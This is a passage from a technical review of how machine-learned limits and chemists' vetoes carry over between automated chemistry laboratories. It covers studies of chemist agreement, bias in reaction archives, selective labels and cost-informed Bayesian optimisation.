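The robot's yield column gives its instrument's estimates of the product in the unpurified mixture, while the manual column gives yields after purification, which always loses some product. Before purification, the manual yields for the singly protected glucoside and galactoside were about 72% and 54%, slightly higher than the robot's. Faurschou and colleagues consider only three of the seven manual results significantly worse: the one that gave only a trace of product, and the two where the yield fell from 95% to 57% and from 89% to 59%.

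Scale is an unlikely explanation for those three. A fivefold increase in volume reduces cooling per litre by about 40%, but vessels this small still lose heat quickly. Several other things changed too:

- The robot stopped each reaction with methanol. By hand, the chemists used a different compound, an amine, because methanol left a by-product that was hard to remove.
- The robot's vials stood open for a significant time after it added benzoyl chloride. The manual reactions took place in a closed flask under nitrogen.
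- The robot worked in ordinary air. The chemists did not dry the solvents or glassware for the manual reactions, but they still expected the amount of water present to differ.

Faurschou and colleagues suspect that the amine caused the two large drops by making benzoyl groups move to other positions on the sugar. For the trace result, they point to the different vessels and atmospheres. They saw vapour when they added the benzoyl chloride by hand, and they think hydrogen chloride gas caused it. The gas may have escaped from the robot's open vials but stayed in the closed flask and interfered with the reaction.

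If so, the reaction's success depended on a feature of the robot that was not one of its adjustable settings. A classifier trained on the robot's runs would mark those conditions as feasible, and a chemist who relied on it would get almost no product. The reverse could also happen, since a reaction that fails in moist air might work in a dry flask.

Faurschou and colleagues conclude that their conditions are "not scale and equipment independent". Their comparison does not separate the causes, but with a few more runs they could repeat the manual procedure with 50 mg to isolate the effect of scale, or use the amine on the robot to isolate the effect of how the reaction is stopped. They also advise considering the move to ordinary laboratory work early in a project, which might have led them to start with a different way of stopping the reaction.

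### Instruments and laboratories at the same scale

Little evidence exists about moving learned limits between instruments or laboratories that work at the same scale. The tests with two engines are the closest, but they used measured temperatures, and an engine test bench is very different from a chemistry laboratory. Faurschou and colleagues compared yields across a modest change of scale and a large change of equipment, but they did not fit a boundary.

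Most successful transfers in chemistry kept the equipment the same. Taylor and colleagues changed the substrate but not the flow reactor, and Faurschou and colleagues ran all their sugar campaigns on one robot. Hickman and colleagues' Buchwald–Hartwig data came from a single database, and Senthil Vel and colleagues suggest that such uniform experimental conditions helped the transfer. These results provide little evidence of how a model would perform on another laboratory's instruments.

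The risk is probably greatest where a result depends on something the settings leave out. Karan, Chen and colleagues optimised a lithium–halogen exchange, a reaction so fast that it can finish before the reagents have fully mixed. Their flow system controlled temperature, time in the reactor and the proportions of the reagents. A laboratory with a slower mixer could match all three and still get more by-products. Mixing time would then be a useful descriptor that a laboratory could measure on each instrument.

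When failures are harmless, testing an old limit on a new instrument can take only a few runs. Suppose temperature is the only adjustable setting, its range spans 64 °C, and the reaction always fails above some limit. Six runs, each halving the remaining range, will locate the limit to within 1 °C. If the old limit is correct to within 8 °C in either direction, four runs are enough. If all four succeed or all four fail, the limit has probably moved by more than 8 °C, and the laboratory should search the full range. The old data save only two runs in this example, but they could save many more in a campaign with five or six settings, where the boundary is a surface rather than a single temperature.

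## What chemists' choices and rejections record

A laboratory that inherits limits from another has different people as well as different instruments. It can check an old temperature limit with a few runs, but a veto also depends on who made it. Studies of chemists give some idea of how much a rejection depends on the experiment and how much on the person. Most of these studies come from drug discovery, where chemists review long lists of molecules and discard the ones they would not pursue. Algorithms that learn from accept-or-reject labels would receive much the same kind of data.

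### Whether other chemists reject the same compounds

*Assessment of the Consistency of Medicinal Chemists in Reviewing Sets of Compounds* (Lajiness, Maggiora and Shanmugasundaram, 2004) came close to testing directly whether one person's vetoes hold for other people. When the drug company Pharmacia was acquiring compounds, its chemists could reject any they considered undesirable, for any reason. In 2002 the company split about 22,000 compounds into 11 lists. Without telling the 13 reviewers, the researchers added to each list 250 compounds that a very experienced senior chemist had already rejected.

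The reviewers were not very consistent in which compounds they rejected, which suggests that a rejection did not mainly record a defect in the compound. Most of them reviewed two lists, so they also judged the hidden compounds twice. *Extracting medicinal chemistry intuition via preference machine learning* (Choung, Vianello and colleagues, 2023) describes the agreement in this and similar work as weak, both between chemists and between one chemist's earlier and later judgements.

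Lajiness and colleagues also point out that rejecting a compound effectively removes structurally similar ones from consideration. A model trained on the rejections would do this explicitly and on a larger scale.

For *Inside the Mind of a Medicinal Chemist* (2012), Kutchukian, Vasilyeva and colleagues asked 19 chemists at three Novartis sites to review about 3,700 fragments, small molecules that serve as starting points for drugs. The chemists marked the ones they would be willing to follow up. Of these 3,700 or so fragments, 227 appeared twice, in separate batches. The researchers measured agreement with a similarity score from 0 to 1 that counts both shared acceptances and shared rejections.

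Choung and colleagues, also at Novartis, showed chemists two molecules at a time and asked which they preferred. Two preliminary rounds, with 9 and 14 chemists, each included 200 pairs to measure agreement between people and 20 repeated pairs to measure consistency. They reported kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $p_e$ the rate expected by chance.

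| Study and measure | Between chemists | Same chemist, asked twice | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kutchukian and colleagues, similarity | 0.28 | 0.52 | About 0.33 or lower |
| Choung and colleagues, round 1, kappa | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Choung and colleagues, round 2, kappa | 0.32 | 0.59 | 0 |

If chemists choose each of the two answers equally often, a kappa of 0.32 to 0.40 means that two chemists agree on 66% to 70% of pairs, and a kappa of 0.6 means that a chemist who sees the same pair again gives the same answer 80% of the time. So even a perfect model of one chemist would fail to predict some of that chemist's labels.

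The similarity score is harder to interpret. Two people who each accepted a random half of the fragments would both accept a quarter and both reject another quarter, which gives a score of about 0.33. The score is lower if they accept very different shares. An average of 0.28 between chemists is therefore close to chance, although the chemists were clearly more consistent with themselves than with each other.

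### Strictness, and how much depends on the question

Part of the disagreement came from differences in how strict the chemists were. They accepted from 7% to 97% of the fragments. Those who said they picked only the best accepted 13% on average, compared with 61% for those who said they excluded only the worst. A chemist who accepted 13% and one who accepted 61% would disagree on 48% of the fragments even if they ranked them all identically.

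A model can allow for strictness by giving each chemist $j$ an offset $b_j$:

$$P(\text{reject}\mid x, j) = S(g(x)+b_j)$$

If $g(x)=1$, a chemist with an offset of 0 rejects the experiment 73% of the time, one with an offset of 1 rejects it 88% of the time, and one with an offset of −2 rejects it only 27% of the time. A new laboratory could keep the old $g$ and estimate its own chemists' offsets from a modest number of labels. But this works only if the chemists rank the experiments in roughly the same order, and Kutchukian and colleagues found cases where they did not. One chemist favoured molecules with one or two separate rings and disliked certain structures of three fused rings, while another had the opposite preferences, so the same $g$ can't fit both chemists, whatever their offsets.

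At least three-quarters of the chemists agreed on only 8% of the fragments, rejecting 7% and accepting 1%. An average rejection rate slightly above half is enough to produce an imbalance this large. The chemists rejected 55% of the fragments on average, and if 19 people each rejected fragments at random at that rate, at least 15 of them would agree to reject about 2.8% and to accept about 0.3%. The real figures are higher, so some of the agreement is genuine. Kutchukian and colleagues suggest that people remember bad examples better than good ones, which would be encouraging for anyone hoping to reuse vetoes, but the imbalance can be explained without this.

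These results probably understate how much chemists would agree about an optimiser's proposals. The researchers had already filtered out fragments with undesirable structures, so the chemists never saw the ones that were easiest to reject. An optimiser with no chemical knowledge built in would make many proposals that are easy to reject.

How much chemists agree also depends on what they are asked. Kutchukian and colleagues cite earlier work in which chemists rated how hard compounds would be to make. The squared correlation between two chemists' ratings was 0.73 to 0.84 in one study and 0.50 to 0.63 in another. For ratings of how much a compound resembled a drug, it was 0.40 to 0.56. Difficulty of synthesis is the closer of the two to a feasibility constraint, so vetoes made because an experiment cannot work may carry over between chemists better than vetoes made because an experiment looks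 unpromising. None of these studies asked chemists to identify dangerous experiments. Most chemists would presumably agree about the danger of heating a solvent past its boiling point in a sealed flask, and the low agreement about drug candidates is not evidence either way.

*Automating Chemical Reasoning in High‐Throughput Phase Identification With a Probabilistic, LLM‐Guided Framework* reports a newer comparison, on a task closer to the work of an automated materials laboratory. Four chemists examined X-ray diffraction data from 20 samples and chose the more credible of two interpretations, or answered "both" or "neither". Depending on the pair, two chemists gave the same answer for 35% to 70% of the samples, or 65% to 85% if "both" counts as compatible with either interpretation. The chemist with the most laboratory experience agreed most with the others, and the two with mainly theoretical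 backgrounds agreed least. Four people are too few to show that experience caused this difference, but the pattern is a reason to record who made each judgement.

### Stated reasons and inferred reasons

Recording the reason for each veto would be useful in a new campaign if chemists can report their reasons accurately. To check whether they can, Kutchukian and colleagues trained two kinds of classifier on each chemist's selections to find which properties best predicted them, then asked the chemists after the review which properties they had considered.

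The chemists named about eight properties each, but about two were enough for the classifiers to predict their choices. The properties a chemist named were not systematically related to the ones that predicted that chemist's choices, whereas the two kinds of classifier largely agreed with each other. For one chemist, who preferred larger fragments, fragment size was the best predictor, but the chemist did not list it as a consideration.

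Kutchukian and colleagues conclude that chemists are often unaware of what drives their decisions. They tested the method on simulated reviewers with known criteria and found that it could recover at least four criteria, so the low count is not simply a limit of the method. But a classifier finds the properties that affect decisions on many fragments. If a chemist rejects every fragment with a certain reactive group, and only 1% of the fragments contain it, the classifier can leave that rule out and be almost as accurate. A chemist who reports such a rule may therefore be describing a real one that the classifier missed. In a laboratory, a rule that rarely applies could well be needed to prevent an accident.

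How reliable chemists' reasons are may also depend on when they give them. One chemist wrote a list of desirable features before starting and used it as a reminder throughout. Several of those features showed up in the selections, but other properties the chemist reported did not. This is a single case, but it suggests asking chemists for their criteria before a review instead of reconstructing them afterwards.

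### Popular reagents that work no better

Disagreement between chemists does not show who is right, and chemists who agree can share the same mistake. Testing their judgment means running the experiments they normally avoid. Jia, Lynch and colleagues (2019) ran such experiments in *Anthropogenic biases in chemical reaction data hinder exploratory inorganic synthesis*, using metal oxide crystals that form around an organic amine in hot water under pressure.

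Of the 415 amines found in published crystal structures, the 70 most common appeared in 79% of the structures. These amines might be cheaper or easier to buy, or they might form crystals more readily, so the pattern alone doesn't show that chemists' choices were biased.

To test these explanations, they selected 55 amines, all available from major suppliers. The popular amines did not differ significantly in cost from the rest. They planned ten reactions with each amine, choosing the acidity and the amount of amine at random within practical limits. The students who scored the crystals did not know which amines were popular.

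| Amines | Number tested | Gave good crystals at least once |
|---|---|---|
| Popular | 27 | 17 (63%) |
| Rare or absent in the published structures | 28 | 21 (75%) |

The difference between the groups could easily be due to chance ($p=0.26$). The sample is too small to show that the two groups are equally good, but popular amines are unlikely to be much better. All the reactions made vanadium borates, whereas the popularity figures cover metal oxides in general, so some amines may be popular because they work well in other materials.

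Reaction conditions followed habit as well. Over three years, three students had run 557 vanadium borate reactions, almost all at pH 8, the value in the first published report. In the random experiments, higher pH values worked more often, so pH 8 was a sensible starting point, but a wide range of values produced good crystals.

None of these were vetoes, because nobody had proposed the missing experiments. If an algorithm had proposed a run at pH 4, a student with the same habit might have rejected it. The archive would then have contained an explicit label against pH 4, which looks like evidence, instead of an empty region where a good model's predictions would be uncertain.

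### What a model learns from habitual choices

Jia and colleagues then trained one group of classifiers on the students' reactions and another on the random ones. Both training sets included failures and covered the same 37 amines, so they differed mainly in reaction conditions. They tested the best classifier from each group on 110 new reactions, 41 of which succeeded, using 11 other amines.

| | Students' reactions | Random reactions |
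|---|---|---|
| Training reactions | 467 | 370 |
| Accuracy | 69% | 79% |
| ROC-AUC | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| Share of successes identified | 46% | 85% |

The classifier trained on the students' data was only six percentage points more accurate than always predicting failure, which would have been right 63% of the time. Used as a constraint, it would have blocked about 22 of the 41 successful reactions, compared with about six for the other classifier. It would have blocked every successful reaction for two of the seven amines that gave good crystals.

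The two classifiers disagreed on 23 of the 110 reactions. The one trained on the students' data predicted failure for all 23 and was wrong about 16 of them. Most of its mistakes therefore had the effect of an overcautious veto.

The test reactions also came from a random procedure, which favours the classifier trained on random data. If the new campaign had stayed near pH 8, the students' data might have been just as useful. A follow-up supports this caution, because the students' data gave good predictions over a narrow range but missed opportunities outside it. Jia and colleagues selected reactions that only one of the two models predicted would work, and ran ten for each model and amine where such reactions existed. For two amines, both models had such reactions, and 16 of the 20 predicted by the model trained on the students' data worked, compared with 12 of 20 for the model trained on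 random data. For the other six amines, only the model trained on random data had such reactions, and at least one worked for each amine.

An optimiser in a new campaign will often propose experiments outside the old range, which is partly why laboratories use one. A model trained on one chemist's rejections may then reject those experiments in another laboratory only because that chemist never tried anything like them. The second laboratory would be following the chemist's habit without being able to ask the reason for it.

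Jia and colleagues recommend listing the options, excluding those that are impossible, unsafe or too costly, and sampling at random from the rest. This removes habit from the choice of experiments, but people still decide what to exclude, so it works best when they give reasons that someone can check.

### The case for pooled judgement

Popularity is sometimes a good guide. Jia and colleagues themselves mention protein crystals, where 36% of database entries report using the additive polyethylene glycol. Its true success rate is 59%, so chemists who choose it are following a real pattern. *Yield Prediction of Organic Reactions in Biased Data Sets via Positive-Unlabeled Learning* calls the preference for familiar conditions and accessible reagents a rational strategy, even though it skews the data. Positive-unlabelled learning treats cases without a known positive result as unknown instead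 of as failures. A laboratory could treat vetoed experiments the same way when it has no reason to believe they would have failed.

*The Chemical Imitation Game* argues more broadly for expert intuition. An experienced chemist's judgement of a molecule may cover whether it can be made affordably, how the body will break it down, whether its mechanism is plausible and whether it can be patented. Training data capture only part of this knowledge, which is a good reason to consult chemists. But affordability and patents depend on the organisation, so some of the judgement may be correct in one laboratory and irrelevant in another.

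Pooling opinions can reduce the noise in each person's judgement. If each chemist matches the majority view with probability $c$ on each pair of molecules, two chemists agree with probability $c^2+(1-c)^2$. The agreement rates in Choung and colleagues' preliminary rounds imply that $c$ is about 0.8. If the chemists' deviations are independent, a vote among five of them matches the majority view 94% of the time. But voting doesn't correct a shared habit. All three students in the crystal laboratory worked at pH 8, so a vote among them would have strongly favoured that pH.

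In the main part of their study, Choung and colleagues collected over 5,000 comparisons from 35 chemists and trained a neural network to score molecules. The network uses the difference between two molecules' scores to predict the probability that a chemist prefers molecule $i$ to molecule $j$, as chess ratings predict who will win a game. It ranked held-out pairs correctly about 60% of the time, measured by ROC-AUC, when trained on 1,000 comparisons, and about 74% of the time when trained on 5,000. Performance was still rising when data collection ended. Kristiadi and colleagues later used a model trained on these chemists' preferences as their simulated expert.

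No standard computed property correlated above 0.4 with the learned score. The highest correlation was with QED, a formula for how much a molecule resembles known drugs. The score also slightly favoured molecules that are easier to make. Choung and colleagues conclude that the score contains information missing from existing measures. They give examples of unattractive molecules that passed Novartis's filters but ranked poorly on the score.

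The weak correlations don't show whether the scores reflect anything new, because the chemists could have been combining familiar properties in a useful way. A property with a correlation of 0.3 explains 9% of the variation in a score, so ten uncorrelated properties of that strength would together explain 90%. The network's inputs are structural fragments and computed properties, so it can only have learned patterns that these inputs express.

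A comparison with known drugs is better evidence. The learned score separated approved drugs from computer-generated molecules much better than QED did, but the drugs were also considerably larger, and Choung and colleagues acknowledge that size may explain much of the difference. When they compared only smaller molecules, QED also did well, but the learned score was better for large ones.

The score also became unreliable outside the range seen in the data. When it guided a program that generates molecules, pushing it to extreme values produced odd and sometimes invalid structures, and stopping the search near the limits of that range helped. A model of chemists' vetoes would need a similar limit in a new campaign, because it would still return a seemingly confident score for reagents that no chemist had judged.

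After finding reasonable agreement among the 35 chemists, Choung and colleagues stopped showing the same pair to different people and treated them all as a single source of labels. This let them cover more molecules, but it made it harder to distinguish knowledge that chemists share from the habits of whoever saw a given pair. It also affects later uses of the data, such as *A framework for evaluating the chemical knowledge and reasoning abilities*, which used 1,000 of the comparisons to test whether language models' preferences match chemists'. If $c$ is about 0.8, a model that always predicted the majority choice would match only about 80% of the recorded answers.

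### Checking judgements against a measured answer

Comparing pooled preferences with results can help show whether they contain knowledge or only convention, and two recent studies allow this comparison. In *MolProphecy*, chemists corrected descriptions of 62 difficult molecules for which language models had given conflicting accounts. Another model used the descriptions to predict whether each molecule blocks BACE, an enzyme that researchers have targeted in Alzheimer's disease. With the corrections, accuracy rose from 79.3% to 81.5% and ROC-AUC from 0.871 to 0.889. On 62 molecules, the 2.2-point gain in accuracy is only about one more correct prediction.

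*Pyrite* (2026) reports a much less favourable result. Five chemists, averaging more than ten years' experience in computer-aided drug discovery, saw pairs of possible positions for a molecule bound to a protein. They chose the one they thought was closer to the position found by crystallography and explained their choice in writing. They did no better than chance. The researchers had planned to use the explanations to design an automatic ranking method. A method trained on the chemists' choices, without checking them against the crystal structures, would have learned preferences that did not help to find the right answer.

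Neither study involves vetoes, and judging a position from a picture is a different skill from running reactions. The battery experts' advice likewise helped with some electrolytes but not others, so expertise can be real but narrow. A new laboratory cannot tell from an expert's years of experience alone which judgements it can rely on.

A laboratory that inherits vetoes could start with a version of the test at Pharmacia, hiding perhaps 50 of the old vetoes among new proposals and asking its own chemists to review the whole list. If they upheld 40 of the 50, the true rate of agreement would probably lie between 67% and 89%. The list should also include experiments that the first chemists allowed, since a reviewer who rejects everything would uphold every veto. Some proposals should appear twice to show how consistent each chemist is, because two chemists are unlikely to agree with each other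 more often than each agrees with their own earlier decisions. The review would show whether the old vetoes match the new team's judgement. To find out whether that judgement is correct, the team would still have to run some of the rejected experiments, choosing only those where a failure would do no harm.

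## Vetoes made for cost or convenience

A chemist may veto an experiment that is safe and likely to work because the ligand is expensive, the reactor is busy or the product is tedious to purify. *Synergizing chemical and AI communities for advancing laboratories of the future* (2025) describes EDBO, a Bayesian optimisation program that found several good sets of conditions for one reaction. It counts this as an advantage because chemists can then choose between them by cost and convenience. This works well within one campaign, but it causes problems when a model learns from such choices and is then used in a later campaign with different prices.

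### A constructed example with a costly ligand

In an invented example, an algorithm proposes 200 experiments. Forty are hot enough to risk a runaway reaction, and 40 use a costly ligand. The two features are independent, so 8 proposals have both. A chemist rejects every hot proposal as unsafe and rejects three-quarters of the cold proposals with the costly ligand as too expensive.

| Proposals | Number | Vetoes | Reason |
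|---|---|---|---|
| Hot, costly ligand | 8 | 8 | Safety |
| Hot, cheap ligand | 32 | 32 | Safety |
| Cold, costly ligand | 32 | 24 | Price |
| Cold, cheap ligand | 128 | 0 | None |

A model trained on these 64 vetoes learns that hot runs are always unacceptable and that cold runs with this ligand are unacceptable 75% of the time. Both accurately describe what the chemist did.

Then a supplier starts selling the ligand cheaply, and a second laboratory uses the model on 200 proposals with the same mix. If the model vetoes at the rates it learned, it still blocks 24 of the 32 harmless uses of the ligand. If it instead blocks every proposal that is more likely than not to be vetoed, it blocks all 32. The usual measures would cause little concern, because the first version blocks every dangerous proposal and classifies 88% of the 200 correctly. But all its mistakes involve this ligand, which may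 give the best yield.

### When heat and price always occur together

Now change one fact, so that the source campaign used the costly ligand only in hot runs. There are 40 of each, so the hot proposals and the costly ones are the same 40. The chemist vetoes them all and allows the other 160. At least four rules fit this record perfectly:

| Rule for a veto | Hot, costly | Cold, cheap | Hot, cheap | Cold, costly |
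|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hot | Veto | Allow | Veto | Allow |
| Costly | Veto | Allow | Allow | Veto |
| Hot and costly together | Veto | Allow | Allow | Allow |
| Either one | Veto | Allow | Veto | Veto |

The source campaign contains only the first two kinds of proposal, and all four rules agree on those. But two of the rules permit a hot run with a cheap ligand, which is dangerous. Price is then a spurious correlate, as molecular weight was in the solvent example.

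The rule a model learns depends on details that have nothing to do with chemistry. A decision tree can separate the vetoes perfectly by temperature or by price, so the order of the columns or a random number may determine which it uses. A logistic regression that penalises large weights will weight the two equally. If the log-odds of a veto are −4 for a cold run with a cheap ligand and 4 for a hot run with an expensive one, they are 0 for a hot run with a cheap ligand, which is a 50% chance of a veto.

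More data from the same campaign cannot help. Let $D$ be the record, with a label $y_i$ for each proposal $x_i$. The odds between the first two rules are

$$\frac{P(\text{hot}\mid D)}{P(\text{costly}\mid D)} = \frac{P(\text{hot})}{P(\text{costly})}\prod_i \frac{P(y_i\mid x_i,\text{hot})}{P(y_i\mid x_i,\text{costly})}$$

For each proposal in the campaign, both rules give the same chance of a veto, so each factor in the product is 1 and the odds stay the same no matter how many labels are collected.

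A campaign that varies temperature and ligand cost separately can quickly distinguish the two explanations. Suppose the chemist follows her own rule 90% of the time. If she vetoes one hot proposal with a cheap ligand, the odds of "hot" over "costly ligand" rise to nine times what they were, and a second such veto raises them to 81 times. Reviewing a cold proposal with the costly ligand would help to distinguish the remaining rules. The chemist only has to review these proposals, so nobody has to run the experiments.

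Separating the features still leaves the reasons for the vetoes mixed. If the ligand is expensive in the second campaign too, the chemist will veto many low-temperature reactions that use it, and the model will correctly move towards a rule that either feature alone is enough for a veto. But the model won't be able to identify which half of that rule to drop when the price falls.

### How cost shapes a real archive

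Ahlbrecht, Lutz and colleagues (2026), in *Which Reaction Conditions Work on Drug-Like Molecules?*, analysed 66,000 small-scale reactions from a screening laboratory at the drug company Roche. They scored each reagent by how many standard deviations its results lay above or below the average for comparison reactions. For one common type of coupling, between an aryl halide and an unhindered secondary amine, DiMeIHept Cl scored highest of the ligands. The laboratory used it relatively rarely because it costs more than similar ligands. A model trained on the chemists' choices of ligand would therefore learn to avoid the best-performing one.

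Cost can distort a reagent's measured results as well as chemists' decisions to use it. Ahlbrecht and colleagues explain that price, limited availability on a larger scale or difficult purification can keep a superior reagent out of the first screening plates. Chemists may then try it only after other options have failed, so it is tested on the hardest reactions and its score may fall. This is a milder version of the problem with the costly ligand that appears only in hot runs.

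The archive also includes results for two ready-made palladium catalysts containing the ligand SPhos. One had a median score of 1.36 and the other 0.55. But the first had appeared in only two couplings of this type, and the laboratory had never tried both on the same coupling, so the gap could come from the catalysts or from the molecules they had to join. Ahlbrecht and colleagues decline to draw a general conclusion. A single plate comparing both catalysts on the same molecules would be more informative than many more runs of either one alone.

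### Wrong vetoes gather no evidence against themselves

In the constructed example, nobody ran the 24 cold experiments that the chemist rejected for price, so the record would look the same even if all 24 would have given excellent yields. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) studies this problem in areas such as criminal justice, health care and insurance. A court learns whether a defendant returns for trial only if a judge grants bail, so the known outcomes don't come from a random sample of defendants.

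Resources, as well as judgement, can affect which outcomes become known. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) describes a similar problem in medicine, where doctors confirm a diagnosis only in the patients they choose to test, and their choice depends partly on which tests are available. When a chemist vetoes an experiment because of its price, the outcome also stays unknown, even if the chemist has no doubts about the experiment.

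Suppose that 7 of the 8 cold, costly runs that went ahead succeeded. The record alone then shows only that the success rate for all 32 such runs would be between 7 in 32 (22%), if all 24 rejected runs would have failed, and 31 in 32 (97%), if all 24 would have succeeded. To get a single figure, *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) assumes that cases with the same recorded features were selected independently of their outcomes, and that every kind of case had some chance of selection. The first assumption fails if the decision-maker saw something relevant that the record omits. Stanford Engineering gives the example of a judge who notices that a defendant's family has come to court. A chemist might notice that a reagent has changed colour.

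The second assumption fails for the hot runs, because the chemist rejected all 40. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) argues that this is common, since the cases people find easiest to reject never enter the labelled data. No statistical correction can recover their outcomes from the record.

Training on outcomes instead of vetoes can reverse the chemist's bias. *Bias In, Bias Out?* (Rambachan and Roth, 2020) analyses a model trained only on the cases let through by a decision-maker who is biased against a group. In the paper's baseline model, the stronger the bias, the more the trained model favours the group. The chemist in the example might allow the costly ligand only where it looks exceptionally promising, in which case its 7 successes in 8 runs would make it look better than it is. At Roche the effect may be the opposite, because an expensive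 reagent that chemists save for difficult reactions will look worse than it is. A laboratory therefore needs to know when its chemists allowed the costly option before it can tell which way the outcomes are skewed.

Differences between decision-makers can recover some of the missing outcomes. Lakkaraju and colleagues propose a method called contraction, which starts with the cases that the most lenient person allowed. In a laboratory, it could work like this:

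1. A lenient chemist allows 90 of 100 proposals and a strict one allows 60 of another 100. Of the strict chemist's 60 runs, 6 fail.
2. The model ranks the lenient chemist's 90 runs by risk and discards the 30 riskiest, leaving as many as the strict chemist allowed.
3. If only 3 of the remaining 60 failed, the model chose better than the strict chemist at the same level of strictness.

The outcomes are all known because the lenient chemist's runs took place. But the two lists must be comparable, which the laboratory can achieve, for example, by assigning proposals at random. If the lenient chemist works mainly on easy reactions, the model will look better than it is. The method also provides no information about hot runs if even the most lenient chemist rejects them all, as one would hope.

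D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, stresses that the data for judging a new system come from the decisions the system is meant to improve. A laboratory has this problem when it tests a veto model on held-out vetoes. A high score shows that the model imitates the chemist, including the vetoes she made because of last year's prices.

### Recording every reason

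The easiest remedy is to ask the chemist why she rejected each proposal. Recording reasons for 64 vetoes takes about 11 minutes at ten seconds each. When the ligand becomes cheap, the new laboratory can discard the 24 vetoes marked "price" and keep the 40 marked "safety".

A form that accepts only one reason per veto can hide a safety concern. Suppose the chemist ticks "price" for the 8 proposals that are both hot and costly because she notices the price first. When the ligand becomes cheap, the new laboratory will discard those 8 vetoes too. If its software then treats the proposals as allowed, the model will learn that hot runs with this ligand are safe.

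A better form has separate questions about whether the experiment is hazardous, whether it can work and whether it is worth the money. Each question also needs a "not considered" answer, because a chemist who rejects an experiment over its cost may never have assessed its safety. This form takes longer to complete, so some laboratories may prefer to ask all the questions only for proposals that are near a safety limit or use an expensive reagent.

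Stated reasons can also be wrong. The Novartis chemists, for example, often named properties that did not predict their choices. "Too expensive" is easier to verify than most reasons, since the new laboratory can look up the price. If the record includes the original price, the budget and the date, the next team can judge whether the objection still applies. Some laboratory AI agents store their reasons as free text, which can hold these details.

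### Separate models for hazard, feasibility and price

With reasons on record, the laboratory can fit one model to each kind of objection. Let $p_h$, $p_f$ and $p_c$ be the probabilities that a proposal fails on hazard, feasibility and cost. It goes ahead only if it passes all three, so the chance of a veto is

$$P(\text{veto}\mid x) = 1-(1-p_h)(1-p_f)(1-p_c)$$

With invented probabilities for the ligand example, a price cut changes only the last factor:

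| Proposal | Hazard | Feasibility | Price | Chance of veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cold, ligand still costly | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Cold, ligand now cheap | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.07 |
| Hot, ligand still costly | 0.98 | 0.05 | 0.75 | 0.995 |
| Hot, ligand now cheap | 0.98 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.98 |

The laboratory can look up the price, revise the feasibility model when the equipment changes, and keep the hazard model until the chemistry or the vessel changes.

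The formula assumes that the objections occur independently at given settings. If objections to hazard and to price each have a probability of 0.5 but always apply to the same proposals, the true chance of a veto is 0.5, while the formula gives 0.75. If they never apply to the same proposal, the true chance is 1, but the formula still gives 0.75. A laboratory can check for such errors by comparing the formula's predictions with the vetoes it recorded.

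A threshold on the combined probability is also a poor safety rule. A proposal with a hazard probability of 0.3 and no other problems has a 30% chance of a veto, so it would pass a threshold of 0.5. Hazard needs its own, much stricter threshold that applies however well a proposal scores on price and feasibility.

Splitting the data leaves fewer examples for each model. In the constructed campaign, the hazard model has 40 vetoes, the price model 24 and the feasibility model none. Failed runs can supply the missing feasibility labels.

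Separate models do not remove the spurious correlate either. In the second version of the example, all 40 vetoes are labelled "hazard", and all 40 runs are both hot and costly. A hazard model that receives the price as an input can still learn that costly runs are hazardous. Leaving out the price would prevent this, but the ligand's identity predicts the vetoes just as well in that campaign, and a chemist would hesitate to leave it out because some ligands are themselves hazardous. Tri-tert-butylphosphine, for instance, can catch fire in air. The laboratory could replace the ligand's name with properties relevant to safety, such as its reactivity with air and its decomposition temperature.

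### Entering the price openly

Chemists would have less reason to veto expensive experiments if the optimiser took prices into account from the start. Hickman and colleagues, whose optimiser puts every kind of limit into one function, treated cost separately in one of their simulated campaigns. The task was to attach organic groups to C60, a molecule of 60 carbon atoms, in a flow reactor. The search aimed first for a yield of at least 90% and then for a low reagent cost. With flow rates $F_C$ for the C60 solution and $F_S$ for the other reagent, in microlitres per minute, the cost in dollars per minute was

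$$\text{cost} = \frac{168.8\,F_C + 2.674\,F_S}{10^6}$$

The C60 solution costs about 63 times as much per litre, so the searches saved money mainly by using less of it. If the price of C60 halves, the user changes the price figure from 168.8 to 84.4, and the old yield data remain valid.

That formula suits a reagent that each run consumes. Buying a bottle of ligand is different, because once the laboratory owns it, further runs cost almost nothing. Schoepfer, Weinreich and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-informed Bayesian reaction optimization*, designed a method for this situation. It subtracts a cost from the usual acquisition score $\alpha_j$ of each experiment:

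$$\tilde\alpha_j = \alpha_j - S\,c_j, \qquad S = \lambda\,\frac{\max\alpha}{\text{average price}}$$

Here $c_j$ is the price of the ligand, or zero if the laboratory already has it. The factor $S$ puts prices on the same scale as the scores, and $\lambda$, which defaults to 1, sets how much the cost counts.

Suppose ligand A costs $200, B costs $40, and C is free because the laboratory already owns it. Their scores are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and their average price is $80.

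| Cost weight | Ligand A | Ligand B | Ligand C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\lambda=1$ | −1.35 | 0.15 | 0.30 | C |
| $\lambda=0.5$ | −0.23 | 0.38 | 0.30 | B |
| $\lambda=0.1$ | 0.68 | 0.56 | 0.30 | A |

No ligand is ruled out. An expensive ligand is still chosen if its expected benefit is large enough to outweigh the cost penalty, and the penalty disappears as soon as the price falls to zero.

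Because the penalties are scaled by the average price, they stay the same if every price falls by a factor of ten. The method therefore responds to relative prices but does not account for a general fall in ligand prices or a larger laboratory budget. A new team would have to adjust $\lambda$ to reflect either change.

Schoepfer and colleagues tested the method by looking up results in two published datasets. The first covered 1,728 versions of a palladium-catalysed reaction with 12 ligands. Both searches ran five experiments per round and started from data on a cheap ligand that performed badly. The standard search passed 99% yield after 5 rounds and spent $1,592 on average. The cost-informed search took 8 rounds and spent $1,156. They describe this as 38% less, but the difference of $436 is 27% of the standard search's spending. The cost-informed search needed 15 more experiments, so it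 saved about $29 per extra experiment. The standard search would have cost less overall for a laboratory that spends more than that on labour and other materials for each experiment.

In the second dataset, each of four molecules reacted with the same partner, and the aim was a yield above 70%:

| Molecule | Standard search | Cost-informed search | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aniline | $2,474 | $1,124 | 55% |
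| Morpholine | $2,105 | $2,105 | 0% |
| Phenethylamine | $2,170 | $142 | 93% |
| Benzamide | $2,144 | $690 | 68% |

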